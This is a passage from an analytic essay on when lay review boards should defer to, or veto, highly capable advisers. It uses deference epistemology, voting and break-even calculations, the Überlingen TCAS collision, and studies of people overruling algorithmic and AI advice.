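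He accepts that these resources sometimes run out. In an isolated community with only one doctor, a patient might have no rational ground for refusing the pills. He thinks preemptionists can accept this, because many claims that strike laypeople as absurd are true. For example, adding 12 meters to a rope that fits tightly around the equator would let it stand about 1.9 meters off the ground all the way around, but most people guess that the gap would be close to zero. New ideas in any field tend to conflict with what outsiders already believe, so the fact that a claim seems absurd to them is weak evidence that the expert is wrong.

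Both points apply to enhanced advisers. Their most valuable ideas might well look absurd to a board. But a board whose advisers all came from one program would resemble the isolated community, because it would have no independent second opinion to consult.

### A reviewer who thinks she has found a gross error

In the plan discussed earlier, the shutdown limit is a thousand times too high because the adviser confused two units. The limit might simply look too high to a reviewer. Grundmann would tell her to discard that impression, since the adviser knows far more about such limits and has presumably thought about this one. Lackey would let her count it, though it may not count for much.

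Suppose the plan gives the limit in watts on one page and in milliwatts on another, with the same number on both. Grundmann and Lackey would both let the reviewer rely on this contradiction, because noticing it takes logic but no engineering knowledge. They would also both let her rely on the sensor's label if she had read it that morning and knew that the adviser had never seen it. They disagree mainly about hunches, the objections that laypeople are least able to defend.

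The total-evidence view leaves open how much an apparent error should count, which depends heavily on how often the reviewer sees errors that aren't there. Suppose that 5 percent of plans are bad, that one bad plan in ten contains a confusion of units, and that she notices half of these. In a thousand plans, she will correctly flag 2.5 on average. If she also flags one sound plan in a thousand, about 72 percent of the plans she flags will be bad. If she flags one sound plan in a hundred, only about 21 percent will be, though her belief that she has found an error may feel the same in both cases.

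### How many laypeople outweigh an adviser

A board has several members, so the adviser's opinion competes with theirs together. If the judges make their mistakes independently, there is a best way to combine them. Suppose the two possible answers start out equally likely and a judge is right with probability *a*. Her vote then multiplies the odds in favor of her answer by *a*/(1 − *a*). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each judge should have a voting weight of

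w = ln(a / (1 − a)),

and the side with the larger total should win. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) attributes to Nitzan and Paroush the proof, published in 1982, that this rule makes the fewest mistakes when everyone's accuracy is known. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) credits the formula for the weights to Shapley and Grofman, who published in 1984.

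An adviser who is right 95 percent of the time has a weight of ln 19, or 2.94. A layperson who is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If seven independent laypeople all disagree with the adviser, their combined weight is slightly less than hers. With eight, it is greater, but the chance that they are right is still only about 57 percent.

Grundmann uses a similar case to show that preemption allows laypeople to outvote an expert, because he counts agreement among many people as evidence from outside the field. In his case, an expert who is right 90 percent of the time disagrees with 1,000 unanimous laypeople who are each barely better than chance. If each layperson were right 51 percent of the time, 55 of them would be enough to outvote the expert.

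On a board of twelve, members who agree with the adviser add to her side, so at least ten would have to dissent to overrule her. If such a board decided 10,000 questions by this rule, it would correct about 42 of her 500 mistakes on average and overturn about 27 of her correct answers. Accuracy would rise from 95 percent to 95.15 percent. A board of generalists voting on its overall impressions would add almost nothing, even if the votes were weighted perfectly and the members judged independently.

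Laypeople are more useful when the advisers disagree. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a five-person group that does better by giving the weaker members some weight than by following the best member alone. Two members have one third of the weight each, and the other three have one ninth each. Suppose the first two are advisers who are right 90 percent of the time and the others are laypeople who are right 60 percent of the time. When the advisers agree, they decide the outcome. When they split, which happens 18 percent of the time, the laypeople decide by majority and are right 65 percent of the time. The group is right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for one adviser alone.

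The board won't know these accuracies exactly, and doubt about the adviser reduces her weight. Suppose it is 80 percent confident that she is right 95 percent of the time, but thinks that otherwise she is no better than a layperson. It then estimates her accuracy at 88 percent, her weight falls to 1.99, and five independent dissenters outweigh her. Grundmann makes a related concession, that weak evidence of someone's expertise only partly preempts a layperson's reasons.

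Dependence among the reviewers matters much more. If eight dissenters are all repeating one article, they count as a single vote, with a weight of 0.41 if the article is right 60 percent of the time. Even a modest chance of this greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all eight relied on the same article and a 90 percent chance that they judged separately. If the adviser is wrong, the probability of eight dissents is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6⁸, or about 0.075. If she is right, it is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4⁸, or about 0.041. The dissent therefore multiplies the odds against her by about 1.85, compared with 25.6 if the votes were certain to be independent. The chance that she is wrong is then about 9 percent instead of 57 percent. A hundred unanimous dissenters would be slightly weaker evidence than eight, because that many people would hardly ever all agree unless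 they were repeating a common source.

Approval from a reviewer who approves every plan doesn't change the odds that a plan is good, just as agreement from Goldman's second expert, who always follows the first, adds no evidence. If all twelve members set aside their own reasons and adopt the adviser's belief, they will approve unanimously, and readers of the result will learn only what the adviser thought.

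### Trusting someone to decide

The weighting rule treats trust as a number attached to a vote. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) describe trust as a preference about who should decide. On their account, you defer to someone if you would rather have any decision made with her opinions than with your own, as if you were giving her power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

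Dorst and colleagues developed this account because the standard one fails for a *modest* expert, who is not certain that her own opinions are the ones to defer to. Under the standard principle, you adopt her opinions once you know what they are. But you would then know that they are the expert's opinions, and she isn't sure of that, so you can't match her exactly. Under a popular repair, you adopt the opinions she would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. An expert might always give 80 percent probability to whichever of two possibilities is false. If she learned that she was the expert, she could work out which was true, so the repaired principle permits you to defer to her, even though anyone who bet on her actual opinions would lose.

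You can trust someone to decide without agreeing with her probabilities. *Local Trust*, a LessWrong post, describes Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75 percent but is still the better person to decide. Suppose an adviser announces 5, 25, 75 or 95 percent equally often, and the events happen 5, 30, 70 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. A board that would otherwise give every event a 50 percent chance should believe 70 percent when she says 75. But if it has to choose in advance who will place the bets, it can expect to do at least as well by choosing her as by betting on its own 50 percent estimate, whatever the stakes.

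But reviewers vote after they have seen the recommendation. If a bet is worth taking only when the chance of success is above 72 percent, an adviser who announces 75 percent will take it. Reviewers who know about her overconfidence should turn it down. They can therefore trust her completely before she speaks and still sometimes overrule her afterwards, provided they know something about her errors that she hasn't already corrected for.

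You can also trust an adviser only on particular questions. Dorst and colleagues note that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. A board could trust only the factual part of a recommendation.

### Deferring about morality

Some philosophers think there is something wrong with moral deference even when the adviser is reliable. Alison Hills argues that a person who accepts a moral view on trust may know that an action is wrong without understanding why. Such a person can't explain the reasons to others or apply them to a new case, and when she acts on the view she isn't responding to the considerations that make it correct. David Enoch replies that the first concern should be to avoid wronging people. If deferring makes her less likely to wrong others, someone who refuses to defer so that she can exercise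 her own moral understanding puts them at risk for her own benefit.

Baril leans toward Hills's side, since she suggests that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be an important part of living well. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa on the other side. Sliwa points out that a person who worries that her moral judgment is biased can fix this by taking advice but not by deliberating further, because the same bias may affect the deliberation.

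For a board, Enoch's argument seems the stronger. The members are deciding on behalf of other people, and their own moral growth is a small benefit compared with the safety of everyone the plan affects. But his argument needs an adviser who is more reliable about morality, and McGrath argued that nobody has an uncontroversial way to identify one. Grundmann's conditions would also often rule out preemption on questions such as how much risk is acceptable, because people may have reason to think that the evidence permits several rational answers.

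Moral deference can also hide a difference between an adviser's aims and the public's. Any such difference will show in her judgments about which risks are worth taking, so reviewers who defer to her on those judgments lose their chance to notice it.

### Believing and voting

How a reviewer should vote depends on more than what she should believe. Grundmann allows that a patient may be justified in believing a doctor but not in acting on the doctor's advice, because action can require more certainty when a mistake would be fatal. A board member can likewise believe that a plan is probably safe and still vote against it.

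She also can't suspend judgment by vetoing a plan. Keren's third option is available for beliefs because having no opinion differs from having a false one. But a veto leaves things as they were, which may be far worse than carrying out the plan. The decision about the shares is similar, since failing to decide has the same result as deciding not to sell.

A member also does not have to vote according to her final belief. The weighting rule works only if each member reports the judgment she formed before the adviser's opinion influenced her. She may think that the adviser is probably right and still record that the plan looked unsafe to her. Grundmann allows for this when he discusses two eminent moral philosophers, Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot, and supposes that one was slightly more reliable. He considers the objection that it would have been disastrous for philosophy if the other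 had simply deferred and stopped arguing. He replies that what a person ought to believe can differ from what it is useful for her to do.

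## Calculating whether a veto beats following the advice

Premise 3 of the case against the vote, that a dissenting reviewer is probably wrong, leaves out how much harm each kind of mistake does. A board that is wrong in most of its rejections can still do more good than harm if the bad plans it stops would have been harmful enough.

### The break-even condition

Let p be the share of recommendations that are bad. The board rejects a share h of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones. Compared with leaving things as they are, following a bad recommendation loses L and following a good one gains G, so blocking a bad one avoids the loss and blocking a good one gives up the gain.

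A board with a veto gets the same results as one that follows every recommendation, except on the plans it rejects. For each recommendation it receives, it avoids an expected loss of p·h·L and gives up an expected value of (1 − p)·f·G. The veto therefore pays if

p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·G,

which is the same as

L/G > (1 − p)·f / (p·h).

Suppose the board rejects 30 percent of bad plans and 10 percent of good ones. These rates are illustrative, and measured rates vary widely. If 5 percent of 1,000 recommendations are bad, the board blocks 15 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones. The veto is worth having if a bad plan does more than 95/15, or about 6.3, times as much harm as a good plan does good. The board is wrong in 95 of its 110 rejections, so premise 3 is true of it, but if a bad plan does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the board is still better off voting than following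 all the advice.

The table shows what happens to the same board as its advisers improve.

| Share of plans that are bad | Bad plans blocked per 1,000 | Good plans blocked per 1,000 | The vote beats following everything if L/G is above | Rejecting everything beats the vote if L/G is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 95 | 6.3 | 24 |
| 1% | 3 | 99 | 33 | 127 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 99.9 | 333 | 1,284 |

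The break-even ratio is (1 − p)/p, which depends only on the advisers, times f/h, which depends only on the reviewers. When advisers make a tenth as many bad recommendations, the first factor grows about tenfold, so reviewers who haven't improved are worth having only if the disasters they might prevent are about ten times larger. To keep the ratio at 6.3 when only one plan in 1,000 is bad, a board that still catches 30 percent of bad plans would have to reject just 0.19 percent of good ones.

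A board that approves everything has h and f both equal to zero, so it adds nothing. A board that rejects a tenth of all plans by drawing lots has h and f both equal to 10 percent. When 5 percent of plans are bad, it blocks 95 good plans for every 5 bad ones, so it breaks even only if L is 19 times G. At that ratio the average recommendation is worth nothing, and above it the board would do better to stop taking the advice. Rejecting plans at random therefore makes results worse whenever the advice is worth following on average.

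The last column of the table matters because the board could also refuse every plan. In the 5 percent case, it approves 855 good plans and 35 bad ones. If a bad plan does more than 24 times as much harm as a good one does good, the 35 bad plans outweigh the 855 good ones. The vote is therefore the best of the three policies only when L/G is between 6.3 and 24. The size of a possible disaster justifies a lay vote only if the disaster is large, but not so large that a board that misses 70 percent of bad plans is too weak a safeguard.

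### Adding a second approval

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied this trade-off in organizations that choose projects. In their hierarchy, one bureau screens every project and sends those it approves to a second bureau, which must also approve them. In their polyarchy, two firms screen projects separately, and either can accept a project without the other's approval. Their earlier discussion paper (1985) shows that if all the screeners are equally good, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy but also fewer good ones.

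Suppose 100 good and 100 bad projects arrive, and each screener approves 80 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. A single screener then approves 80 good projects and 30 bad ones, the hierarchy 64 and 9, and the polyarchy 96 and 51. The hierarchy does best of the three if the gain from a good project equals the loss from a bad one, and worst if the gain is twice the loss.

Sah and Stiglitz explain this by looking at projects with mixed reviews. Both organizations accept a project that both screeners like and drop one that neither likes. They differ only over projects that one screener likes and the other doesn't, so the hierarchy is better if those projects lose money on average. Ratification is a hierarchy in which the adviser screens first and the board second. Every plan the board rejects has a mixed review, because the adviser recommended it, and the break-even condition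 tests whether such plans do more harm than good on average. In their model, though, the second screener is as able as the first. A lay board is much less able, so its objection is weaker evidence that a plan is bad.

They also point out that the second bureau should take account of what the first has already filtered out. Likewise, a board should judge a plan as one that an excellent adviser has approved, and it should be less willing to reject plans as its advisers improve. The calculation here assumes that the adviser's behavior stays fixed, but in their model, screeners have reason to be less strict when they know that someone will recheck their decisions.

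Requiring more approvals blocks more plans, both bad and good. If any one of twelve members could veto a plan, and each independently rejected 30 percent of bad plans and 10 percent of good ones, the board would block about 49 of the 50 bad plans and 682 of the 950 good ones. The break-even ratio would rise from 6.3 to about 14. Such a board makes sense only when bad plans are very harmful. An organization that used it for ordinary decisions would hardly do anything.

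Reviewing also takes time and money. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs these costs against the gains from more extensive evaluation. If reviewing a plan costs 1 percent of what a good plan is worth, 1,000 reviews cost as much as losing another ten good plans, and the ratio in the 5 percent case rises from 6.3 to 7.

### How readily the board should reject

A board can also change h and f by deciding how suspicious a plan must look before it votes no. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines a similar choice in a procedure where a person and an algorithm judge a case and a second person breaks ties. Adjusting the algorithm's threshold reduces either false positives or missed cases, but increases the other. Investors may want few false positives, while cancer screeners may accept many if missing a malignant tumor is harmful enough.

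Suppose the board's suspicion of a plan follows a bell curve, and bad plans look on average 0.76 standard deviations more suspicious than good ones. A board with this much skill can reject 30 percent of bad plans and 10 percent of good ones, as in the example. If it rejects only 1 percent of good plans, it catches about 6 percent of bad ones. When 1 percent of plans are bad, this more reluctant board breaks even at a ratio of 17 rather than 33, but it stops only 0.6 bad plans per thousand plans reviewed, instead of 3.

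Which setting is better depends on how much harm a bad plan does relative to the benefit of a good one. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, the reluctant board does slightly more good than harm, while the original board does considerably more harm than good. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the original board does about four times as much net good as the reluctant one.

When both mistakes are equally bad, a board with skilled advisers should rarely object. In the 5 percent case, a board with the skill described above would do best by rejecting about 20 plans in a million, 11 of them bad and 9 good. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people advised by an AI system. When the system is more accurate than they are, accepting its advice more readily raises their accuracy. Doing so could beat having a second person break ties, even when people were poor at telling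 good advice from bad.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested overrides with language models on 150 competition mathematics questions. They took a model's most common answer in 16 attempts and replaced it only if enough of eight further responses agreed on a different one. They counted the errors this corrected, which they call rescues, and the new errors it introduced, which they call regressions. When every question counts equally, overriding helps only if rescues outnumber regressions.

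When the eight responses came from a less accurate model, regressions outnumbered rescues if five or six had to agree, while rescues were slightly more common if seven or eight did. At every setting, the data were consistent with no effect on accuracy. Programs that the original model wrote and ran did better, with 2.59 rescues per 100 cases and no regressions when six of eight had to agree. Ma and Zhang did not establish that running the programs caused the improvement, and mathematics models are a distant proxy for a board. Still, the result fits the idea that a weaker judge is most useful when it has a different way of checking.

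### Losses that nobody can undo

So far, L has been the average loss over all bad plans, but a board whose reviewers catch some kinds better than others should use the average over the bad plans it catches. Suppose that 49 of the 50 bad plans each lose as much as a good plan gains, and one loses 1,000 times as much. The average loss is then about 21 times G, well above the break-even ratio of 6.3. If the board has a 30 percent chance of catching each bad plan, it avoids an expected loss of about 315 times G and gives up 95 times G. But if it catches 15 ordinary mistakes and can't recognize the disaster, it avoids a loss of only 15 times G and still gives up 95 times G.

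If a disaster would permanently end the program, L also has to include the value of everything the program would otherwise have done. Suppose 500 recommendations remain, and each has one chance in 1,000 of ending the program. The board could expect about 393 of them to succeed before the first disaster or the end of the series, so L is at least 393 times G. That is above the break-even ratio of 333, even without counting harm to people outside the program.

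Treating the loss L as infinite doesn't help the board decide. Any chance of preventing an infinite loss would outweigh rejecting any number of good plans, so even a board that voted by drawing lots would pass the test. But approving any plan with some chance of disaster would carry an infinite expected loss, so the board would have to reject everything. The argument supports a vote only if L is very large but finite.

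### Rejections that only cause delay

If the advisers can explain a rejected plan better and resubmit it, the board loses only whatever value disappears in the meantime.

Suppose the board gives reasons for its 110 rejections in the 5 percent case, the advisers check each plan again, and the board accepts their second answer. If the advisers find gross errors in all 15 bad plans and withdraw those plans, the only remaining loss is from delaying the 95 good ones. If the delay removes 5 percent of a good plan's value, the veto beats following the advice when a bad plan does harm equal to more than about a third of a good plan's value.

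That works much less well for value divergence. An adviser who has already decided that a risk is worth taking will send the same plan back, and a board that always accepts the second answer will stop none of these plans. The board could instead judge resubmitted plans afresh. If its second judgment were independent of the first, it would permanently reject 9 percent of bad plans and 1 percent of good ones. Allowing for the delays, the break-even ratio would be about 3.1, but the board would block 4.5 bad plans instead of 15. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since reviewers who misunderstood a plan once will probably misunderstand it again.

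### Not knowing how often the advisers are wrong

The board doesn't know p. Someone who opposes the vote because p is tiny assumes that the advisers are as trustworthy as they appear, and the risk that they aren't is part of what the board wants to guard against. A supporter can't just assume that p is large either.

The advisers' record is of limited help, because even after 300 recommendations without a bad one, the rate of bad recommendations could still be 1 percent.

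The board can't learn much about p from the number of plans it rejects, because most rejections are false alarms. With the reviewers in the example, it will reject about 110 plans in 1,000 if 5 percent are bad, and about 100 if 0.1 percent are bad.

When p is uncertain, the expected benefit of the veto depends on its average value, so even a small chance that the advisers are much worse than they seem can greatly increase that benefit. Suppose the board thinks there is a 90 percent chance that 0.1 percent of recommendations are bad and a 10 percent chance that 5 percent are. The average is 0.59 percent, and the break-even ratio falls from 333 to 56. Most of the expected bad plans come from the unlikely 5 percent case. The vote is therefore partly insurance against having misjudged the advisers, and that insurance becomes less valuable as evidence about them accumulates.

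### When leaving things alone is dangerous

A veto is much less attractive if the situation will get worse without the plan. G then includes the harm a good plan would have prevented and may be as large as L. Pilots face an extreme version of this problem when their collision-avoidance system gives an instruction.

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, tracks nearby aircraft and warns a crew when one comes too close. If there is a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb. When both aircraft have the system, it coordinates the advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

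The rules were less clear on July 1, 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane flew toward each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what happened. A Swiss controller was working alone across two workstations, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning. He noticed the danger late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

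The BFU concluded that the two TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. It also found that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The aircraft collided after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

In training objectives circulated in 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had already told pilots to prefer the advisory to a conflicting instruction. But other ICAO procedures left pilots free to use their best judgment, and the Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as more important. The BFU thought that pilots should, in principle, have the final decision, but noted that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give." In October 2002 it recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories, and ICAO approved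 amended procedures for 2003.

The amended rule keeps the exception for danger but limits how pilots can use it. ICAO's procedures give priority to warnings about stalling, wind shear and the ground. ICAO also cautions that an aircraft the pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, particularly at night. Eurocontrol, the air traffic organization, advised that even a crew flying near its maximum altitude should climb at least a little when instructed to climb, FlightGlobal reported.

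The break-even condition helps explain why a ground warning justifies an override but a look out of the window does not. If ignoring a good advisory and following a dangerous one would both cause a crash, L and G are roughly equal, and a pilot should override only when the advisory is more likely to be dangerous than safe. Suppose one advisory in 1,000 is dangerous. If an instrument warns of 90 percent of the dangerous advisories and gives a false alarm for only one safe advisory in 100,000, about 90 of its warnings will be right for each one that is wrong. If a pilot relying on sight rejects half of the dangerous advisories and 1 percent of the safe ones, about 20 of his overrides will be wrong for each one that is right. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a veto can be worth keeping for a few kinds of evidence and harmful for all others.

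The calculation treats each recommendation separately, so it omits a danger present at Überlingen, where the Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. A board that approved a powerful new system but rejected the monitoring its advisers had designed for it could likewise create a risk that would not exist if it had approved both or rejected both.

Pilots have only seconds to decide, so they can't send a TCAS advisory back for a second look, as a board can with most plans. The exceptions to the rule cover dangers the system may miss. Pilots need no exception for value divergence, because TCAS has no aims of its own.

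## Catching gross errors: how often lay reviewers succeed

The board in the earlier example was assumed to reject 30 percent of bad recommendations (h) and 10 percent of good ones (f). Several research teams have measured what people do when they are allowed to overrule another person or a machine. Most of these studies use algorithms or AI systems, so they provide evidence about gross error but almost none about value divergence.

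### Judges who overrule a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 of these decisions by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Under the law there, judges are supposed to release most defendants and consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. An algorithm scores that risk from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommends release or detention. Judges can overrule it for any reason. They overruled 18 percent of its recommendations overall, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

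A judge may accept the algorithm's predictions but overrule it because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which will usually mean more misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

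That group would include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. To estimate the group's misconduct rate, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that judges work on a rota, so defendants are assigned to judges largely by chance. All the judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release more of them than others. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct from 15 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it from 17 percent. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100 percent gives 19 percent, which is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the court had released the whole group. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many risk scores, until they had a comparison for every judge's release rate.

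Without extending that line, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants. But many judges release nearly everyone below most cutoffs, so the line doesn't have to go far beyond the data. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results when they drew the line in other ways.

They found that the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule, so for them h was no higher than f.

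The successful judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups of judges also had similar politics and years of experience, though far fewer of the successful judges had worked in law enforcement. The important difference seems to be how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Some of these appear in the report each judge reads, such as that a defendant is homeless or shows signs of mental illness. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted judges' decisions using only the facts available to the first. The successful judges did better than the predictions of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered helped them, while the other judges did worse than the predictions of theirs.

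Several habits hurt the less successful judges. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the warning signs noted in the report. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges emphasized mental health, drug use and financial resources.

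A board would have trouble recruiting only people like the successful 10 percent. That figure is an estimate for the whole group, corrected for chance. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues generally could not tell reliably which individuals were better than the algorithm, and a board member might never vote on that many plans. The successful judges also benefited because the algorithm ignored facts printed in the same report as its score. An enhanced adviser would presumably take such facts into account.

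### Overruling advice in ten datasets

Bail judges in one city are a narrow sample. *Beyond AI advice*, by Julian Berger and colleagues, pooled ten datasets, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions and other doctors judged growths in the colon. Other participants tried to spot deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, judged whether a review was positive, or predicted which offenders would be rearrested. AI advice on the same cases was right 77 percent of the time overall, from 52 percent for headlines to 87 percent for hotel reviews.

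The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21 percent of cases, and people adopted its answer in 34 percent of those cases. It disagreed and was wrong in another 13 percent, and people kept their own answer in 80 percent of those. So in every 100 cases, overruling the AI saved about 10 correct answers (13 × 0.80) and lost about 14 (21 × 0.66). Always following the AI would have made people right in three or four more cases per 100.

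People kept 80 percent of their own correct answers, but they also kept 66 percent of their wrong ones. The 80 percent figure leaves out cases in which the person had made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to overrule it. The AI was wrong in 23 cases out of 100, and people rejected about 10 of those answers, so h was about 45 percent. They rejected about 14 of its 77 correct answers, so f was about 18 percent. If an adviser were wrong only once in a hundred recommendations and these rates held, the break-even ratio would be about 40.

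These are all averages over very different tasks. In four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues also had to infer how often people changed their minds, by comparing people who saw the advice with those who did not.

The task of spotting fake hotel reviews comes closest to the situation of a lay board with a much better adviser. Without help, people were right 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. People were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they also accepted too little advice overall. Just accepting more would have made them considerably more accurate.

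Unlike most algorithms, an enhanced adviser would explain her reasons. In four of the datasets, some people saw explanations with the AI's answers, such as highlighting on the words that had influenced it most. Overall, the explanations did not clearly improve how well people told correct advice from incorrect. Dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer were no more accurate with explanations than with the advice alone. But an enhanced adviser could make a much fuller case for a plan than highlighted words provide.

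### Judging separately and breaking ties

Berger and colleagues used the same data to test another procedure, in which people never see the AI's advice. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without seeing the advice. The researchers simulated this by combining judgments people had already made on their own.

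In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice, the least accurate third gained 8 points and the most accurate third gained about 2.

The improvement came from accepting more correct answers. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was right, the second person sided with it 71 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for people who saw the advice themselves and had to give up their own answer to follow it. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who saw the advice themselves. On these averages, the second person saves about 6 correct answers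 in every 100 cases and loses about 6, so the whole procedure is about as accurate as following the AI every time.

The gain of 4.45 points is also calculated as if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. Having a second person break ties lowers f from about 18 to 8 percent, but also lowers h from about 45 to 27 percent. On these figures, letting people see the advice and overrule it is better if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it would be for a board that mainly fears disasters.

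The procedure also requires people who can answer the question without help. When people were close to guessing, as with the hotel reviews, their tie-breaking votes were close to guesses too, and three ways of showing them advice with explanations did better. Few lay board members could write an alignment plan to compare with the advisers' plan. They might be able to answer narrower questions, such as which failures a plan should guard against, before reading the advisers' answers.

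### People who accept wrong answers

In other experiments, people resisted much less. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult an AI chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer about half the time and otherwise to give the tempting wrong one with confidence.

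The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with a chatbot opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones, so f was 7 percent and h was 20 percent. People without a chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with one solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. If the wrong answers affected only people who opened the chatbot, they reduced the number of correct solutions by about 27 in every 100 consultations. People with access to the chatbot were still more confident in their answers than people without it.

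The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds for each puzzle. They rejected 28 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 33 percent of its right ones, so their rejections were no better than random. People with no time limit rejected 25 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones. They seemed better at telling right answers from wrong, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

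In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 8 percent of its right ones, compared with 20 and 12 percent for people who had neither pay nor feedback. The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback. Feedback could have helped a lot because it showed people that the chatbot was unreliable, but a board would rarely find out so quickly that its advisers had been wrong.

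Two features of these experiments make them a poor match for a board. They count only the puzzles where people chose to open the chatbot, which someone who already knows the answer has less reason to do. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, hardly more accurate than the people consulting it. The experiments show how little people may check an answer, but they didn't test how people treat an adviser who has earned their trust.

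In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used mistakes that were even easier to confirm. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers, a list of which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

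The teachers' marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair mark on average, so roughly half of the three-point error remained. When the proposed mark was too low, the remaining gap was about 1.6 points if the mark was attributed to an AI system and 1.4 if it was attributed to a colleague. When the proposed mark was too high, the attributed source made no clear difference. Teachers left much of the error in place even when they thought another person had made it, which makes the result more relevant to human advisers.

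Some of the remaining gap may have been deliberate. Teachers commented that they take illness and family circumstances into account when they mark, so a teacher might have seen that the work deserved a 2 and given it a 4 anyway. An average also doesn't show how many teachers corrected the mark completely and how many left it alone. Since every proposed mark was wrong, the experiment can't be used to estimate f. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) registers another trial to test whether more context helps teachers tell good AI marks from bad ones.

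### Whether reviewers form a view first

People seem far more stubborn in the ten datasets than in the puzzle experiments, but much of the difference comes from what the figures count. The 80 percent rejection rate in the ten datasets covers only wrong advice that people already disagreed with. The 20 percent rate in the first puzzle experiment covers all the wrong advice that people asked for, including on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway. The comparable figure for the ten datasets is 45 percent, which removes more than half of the gap.

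The rest may come largely from when people saw the advice. In most of the ten datasets, they gave their own answer first and had to change it to follow the AI. In the puzzle experiments, they could ask the chatbot before they thought about the problem, so they had no answer of their own to defend. The teachers also saw the proposed mark before they chose one. This isn't a clean comparison, because the people and tasks also differed, and Shaw and Nave had the chatbot give wrong answers that most people find tempting.

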